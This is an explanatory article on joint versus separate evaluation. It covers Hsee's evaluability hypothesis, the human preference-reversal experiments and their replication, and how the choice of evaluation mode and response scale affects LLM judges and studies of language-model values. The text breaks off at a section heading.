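# Joint and separate evaluation in measuring what language models value

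## What joint and separate evaluation are, and how language models are questioned

In joint evaluation, a judge sees two or more options together and judges each of them, while in separate evaluation the judge sees and judges only one. People often prefer one option under joint evaluation and another under separate evaluation, an effect psychologists have studied since the early 1990s. Researchers who want to know what a language model values now ask it both kinds of question, as do developers who use one model to grade another's output. They often don't consider that the kind of question they choose might change the answer.

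In an invented example, a foundation uses a language model to help it award a grant. Programme A treats 900 patients a year and has twice filed its accounts late. Programme B treats 300 patients a year and has always filed on time. The foundation puts both descriptions in one prompt and asks which programme should get the money, and the model picks A. It then puts each description in a separate prompt and asks for a rating from 1 to 10, and the model gives B an 8 and A a 7. Someone who ran only the joint question would report that the model gives most weight to the number of patients treated, while someone who ran only the separate ones would report that it gives most weight to filing accounts on time.

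A switch like this, in which the preferred option changes with how the question is asked, is called a preference reversal. The leading explanation for preference reversals in people, the evaluability hypothesis, is that some facts (900 patients a year) are hard to judge as good or bad without a comparison, while others (late accounts) look bad on their own.

Current work on language models uses both kinds of question. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses joint evaluation to compare seven moral principles in pairs, representing each principle with a one-sentence description of someone violating it. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) used both joint and separate evaluation to ask models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose various sums of money.

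### From one option at a time to all at once

The definitions describe two extremes. In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) point out that most real judgments fall somewhere between them. Their example is a house hunter who views homes one at a time as they come on the market and compares each with the earlier ones she remembers. For the same reason, Hsee and colleagues count separate evaluation as pure only when different people judge the different options. If one person judges two options at different times, the later judgment is partly joint.

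Where a language model's evaluation falls on this continuum depends on what earlier material stays in its context, the text it receives with a request. Marks and Vollberg had models rate outcomes on the same scale, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy), under three conditions. In the first, each outcome had its own prompt. In the second, each prompt also included a history of the model's own earlier trials and answers. In the third, all the outcomes appeared in one numbered list. For the two models tested in all three conditions, the pattern of ratings with the history fell, on average, between the patterns in the other two.

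Batching, a common way to save money, also falls between joint and separate evaluation. Developers who need thousands of verdicts often put many items into one prompt and ask for a verdict on each, so the model sees the items together but isn't asked to compare them. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had five fairly small models, of 4 to 9 billion parameters, judge 2,000 items per task, both alone and in random batches of 25. On two of the tasks, flagging harmful comments and grading short student answers, batching changed the decision for 10.9 to 19.8% of items. Reshuffling the items into new batches changed 11 to 22% of decisions, considerably more than rewording the instruction did.

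Xie and Alanwar then edited individual runs to find out how a batch influences each judgment. Swapping in earlier verdicts from another batch changed 7 to 23% of decisions, and swapping in neighbouring texts from another batch changed 9 to 26%. So both the neighbouring items and the model's own earlier answers affect a judgment that looks separate. On an easy task, guessing star ratings from reviews, new batches changed only 2.9 to 3.9% of decisions. Value questions are rarely that easy, so separate evaluation of a language model needs one option per request, with no trace of the other options or their scores.

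### Mode and scale

When the foundation moved from one prompt to two, it stopped showing the programmes together and asked for a number instead of a choice. The first change was to the evaluation mode, which is whether the judge sees the options jointly or separately. The second was to the response scale, which is the kind of answer the question calls for, such as a choice, a rating or a price. Hsee and colleagues take the distinction from Goldstein and Einhorn (1987), and they need it because either change alone can reverse a preference.

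The response scale can affect which products people favour even when the evaluation mode stays the same. In an experiment by Nowlis and Simonson, every participant saw the same set of products together, so evaluation was always joint. People who had to choose one product favoured cheap, lower-quality goods, such as a $139 Goldstar microwave oven, while people who rated how much they intended to buy each product favoured more expensive ones, such as a $179 Panasonic. *Expression Theory and the measurement of apparently labile values* offers a model of how this can happen without any change in a person's underlying preferences. The person expresses the same preference on different response scales, and the expressions need not agree.

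Switching between joint and separate evaluation can also reverse a preference. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked every participant how much they would pay and varied only whether they saw one second-hand music dictionary or two, and the preference still reversed.

Language models are sensitive to the response scale as well. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews studies in which models answered differently when they had to choose from fixed options than when they could answer more freely. The direction of the change varied between studies.

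Crossing mode with scale gives four ways of putting the foundation's question:

| | The answer is a choice | The answer is a rating |
|---|---|---|
| **Joint** (both programmes in one prompt) | Joint choice: "Which programme should get the grant, A or B?" | Joint rating: "Rate each of these programmes from 1 to 10." |
| **Separate** (one programme per prompt) | Separate accept-or-reject: "Should this programme get the grant, yes or no?" | Separate rating: "Rate this programme from 1 to 10." |

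Each row is a mode of evaluation, and each column is a scale. The rating column, where Marks and Vollberg's ratings belong, gives the cleaner test of mode because the model can use the same numbers in both cells. The choice column gives a rougher test. Choosing between two things requires considering both, which is why Hsee and colleagues treat choice as a special case of joint evaluation. The nearest separate question is whether to accept or reject a single programme, so a model can accept both programmes or neither. Prices would form another column.

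### Why pairwise against pointwise is not a test of mode

Machine learning has its own names for two of these cells. In pairwise comparison, which is joint choice, a model picks the better of two items. In pointwise scoring, which is separate rating, it scores one item at a time. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) describes them as the two settings for an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. The two settings differ in both mode and scale, so a difference between their results could come from either or both.

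A typical study, *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), added to answers an appealing but irrelevant feature, such as an assertive tone, and found that pairwise preferences flipped in 35% of cases, compared with 9% for absolute scores. Seeing two answers side by side may make the tone stand out. Or a small change may flip a choice between two nearly equal answers without moving a coarse score. These two figures don't show which explanation is right.

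Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, provide better evidence on how much the scale contributes. They collected both scores and pairwise verdicts from the same judge, Llama-3.1-70B, and found that the two conflicted for 23.32% of pairs. That count includes pairs with equal scores for which the comparison still produced a winner, and equal scores are common on a five-point scale. They then changed how they turned the judge's output into a result, chiefly by using a finer scale and averaging over the probability that the judge gave to each score. Conflicts fell to 14.89%. The judge still saw one answer at a time for scores and two at a time for comparisons, so conflicts fell by more than a third without a change of mode. The remaining conflicts could be due to either the scale or the mode.

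### What a fresh context does

Pure separate evaluation is awkward to arrange with people, because someone who has judged programme A will remember it when judging programme B. Hsee therefore gave each option to a different group and compared the groups' judgements, so no single person judged both options separately.

Unlike the participants, one language model can judge both options separately, each in a fresh context, as many times as the evaluator is willing to pay for. According to OpenAI's *Conversation state*, each text generation request is independent and stateless. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, developers send the full conversation history with each request by default. If a request leaves out programme A, the model has no memory of having rated it.

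The same arrangement lets an experimenter choose any point on the continuum between joint and separate evaluation. Anthropic allows developers to write the model's earlier turns themselves, so a researcher can insert a rating of A that the model never gave and see how it affects the rating of B. Evaluators who want purely separate judgments have to turn off features that carry history over automatically, such as stored conversations. Even in a fresh context, what the model learned in training about medical charities, including roughly how many patients they treat, still affects its rating.

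The labels papers use don't reliably show whether an evaluation is joint or separate. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (Freire, Tan et al., 2024) compares a "single" and a "paired" evaluation mode, but neither is joint evaluation as defined here, because the model processes each scenario alone in both. In the paired mode, the researchers then subtract one scenario's internal activations from the other's.

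### Noise, ties and position

A model usually draws its answer at random from a probability distribution, so the same question can get different answers on different tries. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) lists this inconsistency among the known faults of LLM judges. The remedy is to ask the question many times and report the share of tries that gave a particular answer, though that share has sampling error. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, collected 40 answers per question. At a true share of 50%, that gives a standard error of about 8 percentage points and a margin of error of about 16 points either way. For the difference between two such shares, the margin is about 22 points.

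Ties occur mostly in separate ratings. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten scores for each answer from LLM judges and found that the scores bunched near the top of the scale, with frequent ties. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge the same 7,000 pairs of answers in both formats. Separate scores tied on 59.8% of pairs, even though the scale ran from 0 to 100, because the judge used only about 20 different numbers. Direct comparison tied on 3.9%, even though the prompt explicitly allowed ties.

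Many joint questions are forced choices, in which the model must pick one option and cannot declare a tie or abstain. *Mind the Gap* (2026) contrasts this format with an expanded one in which the model may also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends".

Joint questions also present their options in an order, and some models favour an option because of its place in the prompt, which is called a position effect. Evaluators usually ask in both orders and average the results, but the average can mislead. On one of the value dilemmas that Won and colleagues used, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 20 draws, and did so again in all 20 after they swapped the options behind the letters. Each option therefore averaged exactly 50%, the same figure that a model with evenly balanced preferences would produce. Evaluators can distinguish the two cases only by looking at the results for each order separately.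 A prompt with a single option has no option order, so it avoids this problem.

### The mode gap

It helps to have one number for how far the two modes disagree. The mode gap is the share of joint judgments that favour A minus the share of separate judgments that rank A above B, with ties split evenly:

mode gap = J − S, where S = P(A's rating is higher) + ½ P(the ratings are equal)

To estimate S, an evaluator can pair every separate rating of A with every separate rating of B, so 20 ratings of each yield 400 pairs.

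Suppose the foundation repeats its questions many times. In the joint choice, with each order used equally often, the model picks programme A in 80% of samples. In the separate ratings, A is rated higher in 30% of pairings, the two tie in 20%, and B is rated higher in 50%. Splitting the ties evenly gives A 30 + 10 = 40%. The mode gap is 80 − 40 = 40 points. This is also a preference reversal, because A's share is above half in the joint choice and below half in the separate ratings.

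A gap can occur without a reversal. If every separate rating had been a tie, S would be 50% and the gap would still be 30 points, even though B would never have been rated higher. Coarse scores can produce such gaps without any change in what the model favours. A statistical test is also needed to tell a real gap from sampling noise.

The foundation's 40-point gap still combines the effects of mode and scale, because it compares joint choices with separate ratings. Joint ratings would distinguish the two effects. If they favoured A in 65% of samples, mode would account for 65 − 40 = 25 points, with the rating scale held fixed, and scale would account for the other 80 − 65 = 15 points. Using accept-or-reject questions instead of joint ratings could give a different split, because the effect of mode may be larger on one scale than on another.

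## Preference reversals in people and the evaluability hypothesis

The experiment that introduced joint-separate reversals also changed mode and scale together. Bazerman, Loewenstein and White (1992), in *Reversals of Preference in Allocation Decisions*, described a dispute between two neighbours over a vacant lot between their houses. Participants took the side of one neighbour and judged possible settlements, including these two:

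- $600 for yourself and $800 for your neighbour
- $500 for each of you

When participants saw both settlements together and said which was more acceptable, 75% picked the first. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. People judging a single settlement cared a lot about how they did relative to the neighbour, while people comparing two cared more about their own payoff.

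People made a choice in joint evaluation but gave ratings in separate evaluation, so the difference in response scale could explain some of the reversal. The older reversals between choosing gambles and pricing them have the same ambiguity. Each person also rated one settlement after another, so the separate ratings weren't purely separate.

### Two programmers and one scale

Hsee fixed both problems by asking everyone for a price and giving the separate questions to different people. In one experiment, 112 students at the University of Illinois at Chicago imagined that they owned a consulting firm and needed a programmer who could use a computer language called KY. Each student saw either one or both of two candidates and stated the salary they would pay each candidate they saw.

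| | More experienced candidate | Candidate with better grades |
|---|---|---|
| KY programs written in the last two years | 70 | 10 |
| Grade average, out of 5 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Mean salary in joint evaluation | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| Mean salary in separate evaluation | $26,800 | $32,700 |

The experienced candidate was $2,000 ahead in joint evaluation and $5,900 behind in separate evaluation, a shift of $7,900. To test whether chance could produce such a shift, Hsee used this statistic:

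t = [(M_JA − M_JB) − (M_SA − M_SB)] / √(s²_J/n_J + s²_SA/n_SA + s²_SB/n_SB)

M is a mean, s² a variance and n a number of participants. The subscript J marks the joint group, and SA and SB mark the groups that saw only candidate A or only candidate B. The numerator is the change in A's lead over B between modes, and the denominator is the standard error of that change. The result was about 4.9, which is very unlikely to occur by chance.

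That establishes a shift, but a reversal also requires people to prefer a different candidate in each mode. The preference for good grades in separate evaluation was clear (t = 5.50), but the $2,000 lead for experience in joint evaluation could be due to chance (t = 1.65, p = 0.1).

Hsee's experiment with second-hand music dictionaries has the opposite weakness. One dictionary had 20,000 entries and a torn cover, and the other had 10,000 entries and looked new. The 116 students clearly offered more for the larger one in joint evaluation (t = 7.11), but their preference for the undamaged one in separate evaluation was uncertain (t = 1.69, p = 0.1). The shift between modes was again highly significant. Together, the two experiments are stronger evidence of true reversals than either is alone.

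### When the better option loses

A reasonable employer could prefer either programmer, and a reasonable student could prefer either dictionary. In *Less Is Better*, Hsee (1998) used pairs in which one option was plainly better, but people who saw only the worse option still valued it more than people who saw only the better one did.

In the first of two ice cream experiments, 69 students read about servings sold on a beach. One vendor put 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup, underfilling it, and another put 7 ounces in a 5-ounce cup, overfilling it. In the second experiment, 98 students saw life-size drawings without measurements, and the larger serving exactly filled its cup. Another 104 students priced dinnerware in a clearance sale. The smaller set had 24 pieces, all intact. The larger set had the same 24 plus eight cups and eight saucers. Nine of these 16 extra pieces were broken, which left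 31 intact pieces in the set.

| What participants would pay | Separate: more | Separate: less | Joint: more | Joint: less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream, with measurements | $1.66 | $2.26 | $1.85 | $1.56 |
| Ice cream, drawings only | $1.80 | $2.23 | $2.02 | $1.81 |
| Dinnerware | $23.25 | $32.69 | $32.03 | $29.70 |

The preference reverses in every row, and all six differences are statistically significant. The shift is largest for the dinnerware. People who saw only the larger set offered about $9 less for it than others offered for the smaller one, even though a buyer could throw away the broken pieces and still have seven more intact pieces than the smaller set contains.

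A fourth experiment used separate evaluation only. Its 83 participants imagined a goodbye gift from a friend, either a $55 wool coat from a shop where coats cost $50 to $500, or a $45 wool scarf from a shop where scarves cost $5 to $50. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants who imagined the scarf rated the friend as more generous than those who imagined the coat did (5.63 against 5.00). The gift's price apparently mattered less than its rank among similar gifts.

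Hsee points out that nobody in these experiments knowingly preferred the worse option. Participants who priced one set of dinnerware did not know the other existed, and only the experimenter could see that the worse set had received the higher price.

### How the evaluability hypothesis works

Evaluability is how easily a judge can tell whether an attribute's value is good or bad without comparing it with another. It depends on reference information, which is what the judge knows about the attribute's average, range or distribution. Hsee and colleagues illustrate this with two business school applicants who differ only in their scores on the GMAT admissions test, 610 and 590. They assume that the judge cares about the score and knows that higher is better. In joint evaluation, the applicant with 610 always wins because the judge sees both scores. In separate evaluation, the outcome depends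 on what else the judge knows about GMAT scores.

Without reference information, neither score means much, so both applicants get a roughly neutral rating. A graph of ratings against scores is flat.

If the judge knows the average score, the graph is a step, with scores above the average looking good and scores below it looking bad. If the average is 600, one applicant looks good and the other looks bad, but if it is 500, both look about equally good.

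When people know the best and worst possible scores, their ratings rise with the score, so any two scores get different ratings. The rise is steeper when the range is narrow. The 20 points between the applicants cover a fifth of a range from 550 to 650, but only a twentieth of a range from 400 to 800.

Real judgments only approximate these shapes. Someone who has never heard of the GMAT can still guess from other tests that a score of zero is bad, so the flat line tilts a little. Someone who knows only the average will probably assume that 700 is better than 601, which turns the step into an S-shaped curve.

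Hsee and colleagues tested the three cases on 294 students, who rated an applicant called Jane on her potential to succeed at university, from 0 (extremely poor) to 10 (extremely good). Jane had taken an exam in her own country, and none of the students knew the exam. Each student saw one of four scores with one of three kinds of reference information.

| What the student knew about the exam | 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
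|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, except that higher is better | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average is 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The worst score is 1,100 and the best is 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

In the top row, no two ratings differ significantly. In the middle row, the ratings jump between scores of 1,200 and 1,300, which are on either side of the average, and hardly change elsewhere. In the bottom row, the ratings for all the scores differ significantly from one another. The gap between the lowest and highest ratings is 0.71 points in the top row, 2.28 in the middle and 5.26 in the bottom, although Jane's scores are the same in all three.

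Evaluability therefore depends on the judge as well as the attribute. An admissions officer can easily judge a GMAT score, but most other people can't. Someone can also understand a unit without knowing which values are good. A traveller knows what $50 is, for example, but may not know whether that is a good price for a hotel room in an unfamiliar country. Yes-or-no attributes, such as whether a vase is broken, are usually easy to evaluate because the judge knows both possible values and which is better.

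The hypothesis also offers an explanation for scope neglect, in which people's valuations hardly respond to the size of a problem. Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to prevent the deaths of 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Few people know how many bird deaths a year is a lot, so the hypothesis predicts that answers will barely vary with the number. It also predicts that people will respond more to size when they see several amounts, as Frederick and Fischhoff found when they asked the same people to value goods of different sizes.

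### How a ranking flips

Reversals need a second attribute. Suppose that the foundation choosing between two medical programmes scores each attribute from 0 to 10, giving a weight of 0.6 to patients treated and 0.4 to filing accounts on time:

total = 0.6 × patients score + 0.4 × accounts score

As before, programme A treats more patients (900 a year against 300) and programme B has the better record of filing its accounts. A filing record is easy to judge without a comparison, so A's record scores 3 and B's scores 8 in both modes.

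Someone who judges the programmes separately, without knowing how many patients is normal, might give 5.5 for 900 patients and 5.0 for 300. Programme A's total is then 3.3 + 1.2 = 4.5, and B's is 3.0 + 3.2 = 6.2, so B scores higher.

Side by side, 900 is obviously much better than 300, so the scores for patients might spread out to 7.5 and 2.5. A's total is then 4.5 + 1.2 = 5.7 and B's is 1.5 + 3.2 = 4.7, so A wins. The weights are the same as before, but the two patient numbers now seem further apart.

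B's advantage on accounts is worth 0.4 × 5 = 2 points. A can overcome it only if the two patients scores are more than 2 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 3.3 points apart. Joint evaluation can produce that distance, but so can the right reference information in separate evaluation:

| What the judge has to go on | Patients score, A | Patients score, B | Total, A | Total, B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, no reference information | 5.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 6.2 | B |
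| Separate, the average is 200 patients | 7.5 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 7.4 | B |
| Separate, the average is 600 patients | 7.0 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 5.0 | A |
| Separate, programmes treat 0 to 1,200 patients | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5.7 | 4.7 | A |
| Joint | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5.7 | 4.7 | A |

An average of 200 doesn't help, because both programmes are above it, but an average of 600 falls between them and is enough to change which one wins.

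A reversal also requires that the hard-to-judge attribute matter enough. With a weight of 0.3 on patients and 0.7 on accounts, B would win in both modes, though by less in joint evaluation. Hsee makes this requirement a condition of the hypothesis, which predicts the direction of any reversal but doesn't guarantee one. The option that is better on the hard-to-judge attribute does better in joint evaluation, and the option that is better on the easy-to-judge attribute does better in separate evaluation.

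### Switching the reversal on and off

A researcher could fit this explanation to any reversal by labelling as "hard" whichever attribute lost influence. Hsee guarded against this in the programmer experiment by asking the separate groups to rate, from 1 to 4, how clear an idea they had of what each figure meant. Grades averaged 3.7 and experience with KY averaged 2.1, so the students' ratings matched his labels.

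A more direct test is to change how evaluable an attribute is and see whether the reversal disappears. Hsee did this with 202 students and two CD changers. One held 5 discs and had 0.003% distortion, and the other held 20 discs and had 0.01% distortion. Everyone learned that lower distortion meant better sound. Half also learned that most models ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%.

| What participants would pay | Better sound | More discs | Lead for better sound |
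|---|---|---|---|
| No range given, joint | $228 | $204 | $24 |
| No range given, separate | $212 | $256 | −$44 |
| Range given, joint | $222 | $186 | $36 |
| Range given, separate | $222 | $177 | $45 |

Without the range, the lead for better sound was $68 larger in joint evaluation than in separate evaluation. With the range, it was $9 smaller, a difference that could be due to chance. One sentence of reference information removed the reversal, even though students still found distortion harder to judge than disc capacity (2.53 against 3.22 on the four-point scale).

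An experiment with televisions created a reversal by making one of two attributes easier to judge. Set A scored 90 for clarity and 9 for warranty, and set B scored 40 and 18. When 98 students knew only that higher was better on both, set A came out ahead in both joint and separate evaluation, though its lead in separate evaluation wasn't significant. After the students learned that the warranty figure was a number of months, set A still led in joint evaluation, but set B led in separate evaluation. This test is weaker than the CD changer one, since every student answered the two versions in the same order and B's lead in separate evaluation could have been chance (p = 0.12). It does suggest that having hard attributes isn't enough to cause a reversal, and that one has to be harder to judge than the other.

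### Comparing things of different kinds

Value questions often compare unlike things. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, for example, asked people about multiple myeloma (a blood cancer) among the elderly and about cyanide fishing on coral reefs in Asia. People considered the disease more important in joint evaluation and the fishing more important in separate evaluation.

The two problems share no obvious attribute, so Hsee and colleagues combine the hypothesis with norm theory, Kahneman and Miller's account of how people judge things against what is normal for their category. In separate evaluation, people compare each problem with others in its category. Myeloma seems fairly minor among threats to human health, while cyanide fishing seems serious among environmental problems. The categories provide the reference information, as the two price ranges did for the scarf and the coat. In joint evaluation,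 people compare the two problems directly, and most think human health matters more.

Percentages can have a similar effect. Hsee and colleagues describe one programme that saves 20% of 50,000 endangered birds and another that saves 80% of 5,000. The first saves 10,000 birds and the second 4,000, but they expect people to favour the second in separate evaluation because 80% sounds like much more than 20%. Their example is hypothetical, but it is a variant of a real result from Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, who found more support for saving a fixed number of lives when fewer lives were at risk.

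Researchers have found reversals in other areas too. Lowenthal presented people with two political candidates, one who would bring 5,000 jobs but had a misdemeanour conviction, and one who would bring 1,000 jobs and had a clean record. The first got more votes when people chose between the two, but the second got better ratings from people who judged the candidates separately. Later work compared joint and separate evaluation in hiring, including the influence of gender stereotypes.

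### The 2023 replication

In *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) repeated three of the 1998 experiments with 403 participants, following a preregistered plan. The table gives effect sizes (differences between averages divided by a standard deviation), with the replication's confidence intervals in brackets. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

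| | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Scarf over coat, separate | 0.70 | 0.99 (0.72 to 1.26) |
| Less ice cream over more, separate | 0.74 | 0.32 (0.07 to 0.56) |
| Smaller dinnerware set over larger, separate | 0.97 | 0.76 (0.50 to 1.02) |
| More ice cream over less, joint | 0.92 | 0.33 (0.23 to 0.43) |
| Larger dinnerware set over smaller, joint | 0.37 | 0.09 (−0.05 to 0.23) |

The replication reproduced the separate results. The joint results were weaker, and the interval for dinnerware includes zero, so the replication didn't confirm that people prefer the larger set when they see both. The replication's joint figures are only roughly comparable with the originals because they use a slightly different standard deviation, calculated from the difference between each person's two prices.

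The weak joint result matters because joint evaluation is the control condition. If people just disliked owning a set with broken pieces, they would pay less for the larger set when they saw it alone, whether or not 31 pieces was hard to judge. But they would also dislike the broken pieces in joint evaluation, so a clear joint preference for the larger set would count against this explanation. A member of the replication team discussed this problem in *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a talk at a conference of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, and suggested that the proposed mechanism may lack support.

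That worry is reasonable for the dinnerware, though the strong preference for the smaller set in separate evaluation disappeared when people saw both sets. The ice cream preference still reversed. The replication didn't include the CD changers, which are better evidence for the mechanism because Hsee varied evaluability itself. That result still comes from a single experiment with 202 students across six conditions, and it should be replicated with a large sample.

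### A more general theory

*General Evaluability Theory* (Hsee and Zhang, 2010) extends the work on reversals to the broader question of when people respond to differences in something they care about. *Joint evaluation versus single evaluation* (Lu and Hsee, 2018) lists the theory's three factors as the evaluation mode, the judge's knowledge of the attribute, and the nature of the attribute, meaning whether people's sense of good and bad values is inborn or learned. For example, people don't have to learn that a freezing room is too cold, but they need some experience of petrol prices to judge whether petrol is expensive.

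With the CD changers, knowing the range had much the same effect as seeing a second product, which shows that one factor can substitute for another. The third factor is difficult to apply to a language model, because it has no body with which to feel cold and presumably learned which temperatures are unpleasant from training.

According to *When Is More Better?* (2005), people become less sensitive to amounts when they judge options separately, find the amounts hard to evaluate, or rely on feeling rather than calculation. A language model that works through the arithmetic before it answers might therefore be more sensitive to amounts than one that answers immediately.

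### Rival explanations

*Negotiating with Yourself and Losing* (Bazerman, Tenbrunsel and Wade-Benzoni, 1998) explains the reversals as a conflict between what people want to do and what they think they should do. A person judging one option has little need to justify the answer, so the emotional "want" tends to prevail. Choosing between options calls for reasons, which strengthens the "should". In the neighbour dispute, people want the equal split because getting less than the neighbour feels bad, but they think they should take the larger payoff.

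Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2008), in *Harnessing Our Inner Angels and Demons*, define these terms more precisely. Of two options, the "want" option gives more satisfaction immediately but less in total over all later periods. They argue that this account also explains Hsee's results, since a torn cover or a broken cup causes an immediate bad feeling, while people know they ought to care about the number of entries or intact pieces.

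Hsee and colleagues find this plausible for disputes about money and fairness but see two problems with it as a general explanation. First, it's often unclear beforehand which attribute is the "want" attribute. For a programmer, it could be grades or experience. Second, the account doesn't explain why telling people the range of distortion figures should remove a reversal. The second objection is more serious, because people can come up with a plausible story about wants for almost any pair of options once they know the result.

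The evaluability hypothesis does not easily explain similar reversals that Bazerman and colleagues found when business students judged job offers. One job paid more than the other but paid other new hires even more. Business students presumably know roughly what salaries are normal, so they should have been able to judge each salary on its own. Hsee and colleagues reply that seeing two offers may have made the salaries even easier to judge. That may be true, but a researcher could say the same about any attribute that gained influence in joint evaluation, which would protect the hypothesis from every counterexample.

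Hsee describes another explanation, which does not require people to be ignorant of anything. It assumes that each extra dollar adds less value than the one before, and that people value each option as a whole in separate evaluation but value the differences between options in joint evaluation.

In the neighbour dispute, suppose for illustration that the value of a sum of money is its square root. In separate evaluation, $600 is then worth √600 − √500 ≈ 2.1 points more than $500. In joint evaluation, the person values the $100 difference directly, which is worth √100 = 10 points. Being $200 behind the neighbour reduces the value of the $600 option equally in both modes, because the equal split has no gap and the difference between the two gaps is therefore also $200. If that reduction is 4 points, the equal split wins by 1.9 points in separate evaluation and loses by 6 in joint evaluation.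 This explanation suits the neighbour dispute, where everyone knows what a dollar is worth, but it doesn't readily explain the effect of range information on the CD changers.

Researchers have debated what causes these preference reversals for almost as long as they have known about them. *Explaining how preferences change across joint versus separate evaluation* (Bazerman et al., 1999) reviewed three competing explanations and tried to integrate them. Lu and Hsee add others, including one in which the second option gives people information about what is available. More than one of these causes may contribute to the reversal in a single experiment.

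### Predictions for language models

Applying the hypothesis to a language model requires knowing which attributes the model finds hard to judge. Hsee's students are a poor guide because a model has probably read about GMAT scores, hotel prices and distortion in audio equipment, and may find all of them easy. It may also have read about the experiments themselves and learned the expected answers. A fair test would use invented attributes, like Jane's exam, and first measure their evaluability by collecting separate ratings over a range of values. If the ratings changed steeply with the values, that would mean the model finds the attribute easy to judge. The response scale should stay the same in joint and separate evaluation.

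The hypothesis then makes four predictions:

1. Attributes that are hard to judge alone will weigh more in joint evaluation. If option A is better on the hard attribute and option B on the easy one, A should do better in joint evaluation, which makes the mode gap positive. A consistently negative gap would contradict the hypothesis, while a positive gap without a reversal would not.

2. Separate ratings of a hard attribute will be flat or step-like in amount. A model that rates programmes treating 300, 900 and 2,700 patients, each in a fresh context, should give them similar scores unless it knows what is normal. If it knows only the average, the scores should jump there. In joint evaluation they should rise with every increase.

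3. Reference information will shrink the mode gap. Adding the attribute's range to both the joint and the separate prompts should bring the two modes closer together, mainly by changing the separate answers. The information has to separate the options, so an average that lies below both of them should do little. This prediction does most to distinguish the hypothesis from its rivals, since neither the "want" and "should" account nor the square-root example gives a reason for the gap to shrink.

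4. Attributes that are easy to judge alone will produce no reversal. Fox and Tversky found no reversal in people when two gambles differed only in their chance of winning, which Hsee and colleagues attribute to probabilities being fairly easy to judge alone. If a model's separate ratings rise steeply on both attributes and its preference still reverses, the cause must lie elsewhere, perhaps in a position effect or in something like the conflict between "want" and "should".

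## Ratings of gains and losses, one at a time and in a list

Marks and Vollberg's experiment is close to a direct test of the second prediction, that ratings of a hard-to-judge amount will be flat or step-like in separate evaluation and rise steadily in joint evaluation. It used the same rating scale in both modes, so the results can't be due to a difference between ratings and choices.

In each trial, a model reads that it is about to pick one of two shapes at random. In some trials, one shape wins it a stated sum and the other wins it nothing, and the model rates how it would feel if it won, from −50 to +50. Other trials replace the win with a loss. The 20 sums range from £0.20 to £12, which makes 40 outcomes across wins and losses. A second study uses the same 20 numbers as percentage changes in a share price. The model reads that it can't remember whether it owns the stock, and rates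 how it would feel on finding out that it does.

Marks and Vollberg ran each model 30 times in each of three conditions: separate prompts, prompts with a history of the model's earlier trials and answers, and a single list that mixed wins and losses.

They tested ten models. Nine were chat models from Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, OpenAI and Moonshot AI, and the tenth was a base model, which is trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. They tested only OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in all three conditions, and used only those two in the stock study.

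### The fitted curve

Marks and Vollberg summarised the ratings with a power function, where x is the size of the gain or loss:

rating of a gain = β × x^ρ

rating of a loss = −β × x^ρ

Gains and losses each have their own β and ρ. Because 1 to any power is 1, β is the fitted strength of feeling about £1. The exponent, ρ, sets the shape of the curve. If ρ is 1, the curve is a straight line, and ten times the money gets ten times the rating. If ρ is 0, all gains get one rating and all losses get another, so the graph is a step at zero. In between, a £10 gain gets 10^ρ times the rating of a £1 gain, which is about 1.6 times when ρ is 0.2 and about 9.5 times when ρ is 0.98.

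| Exponent (ρ) | Pounds, gains | Pounds, losses | Stocks, gains | Stocks, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, separate | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Kimi K2.5, history | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Kimi K2.5, list | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5 nano, separate | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5 nano, history | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 nano, list | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

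In every column, the exponent rises from separate to history to list. Putting Kimi's fitted curves for the pounds study back into points on the scale shows where the change comes from:

| Kimi K2.5's fitted rating | Win £1 | Win £10 | Lose £1 | Lose £10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 18 | 29 | −15 | −23 |
| History | 11 | 40 | −13 | −42 |
| List | 5 | 42 | −6 | −44 |

Ratings of small sums fell and ratings of large sums rose when the sums were rated in a list instead of one at a time. A £1 win got almost two thirds of the rating of a £10 win when each was rated on its own, but about a ninth in the list.

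The other seven chat models answered only in the separate condition, and their ratings were compressed too. Across all nine models, the exponents for separate ratings in the pounds study ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. GPT-4o mini was the most extreme. Its fitted curve gives a rating of 46 for winning 20p, on a scale that stops at 50. It gives −29 for losing 20p and −31 for losing £12.

### How well the evaluability hypothesis predicts this

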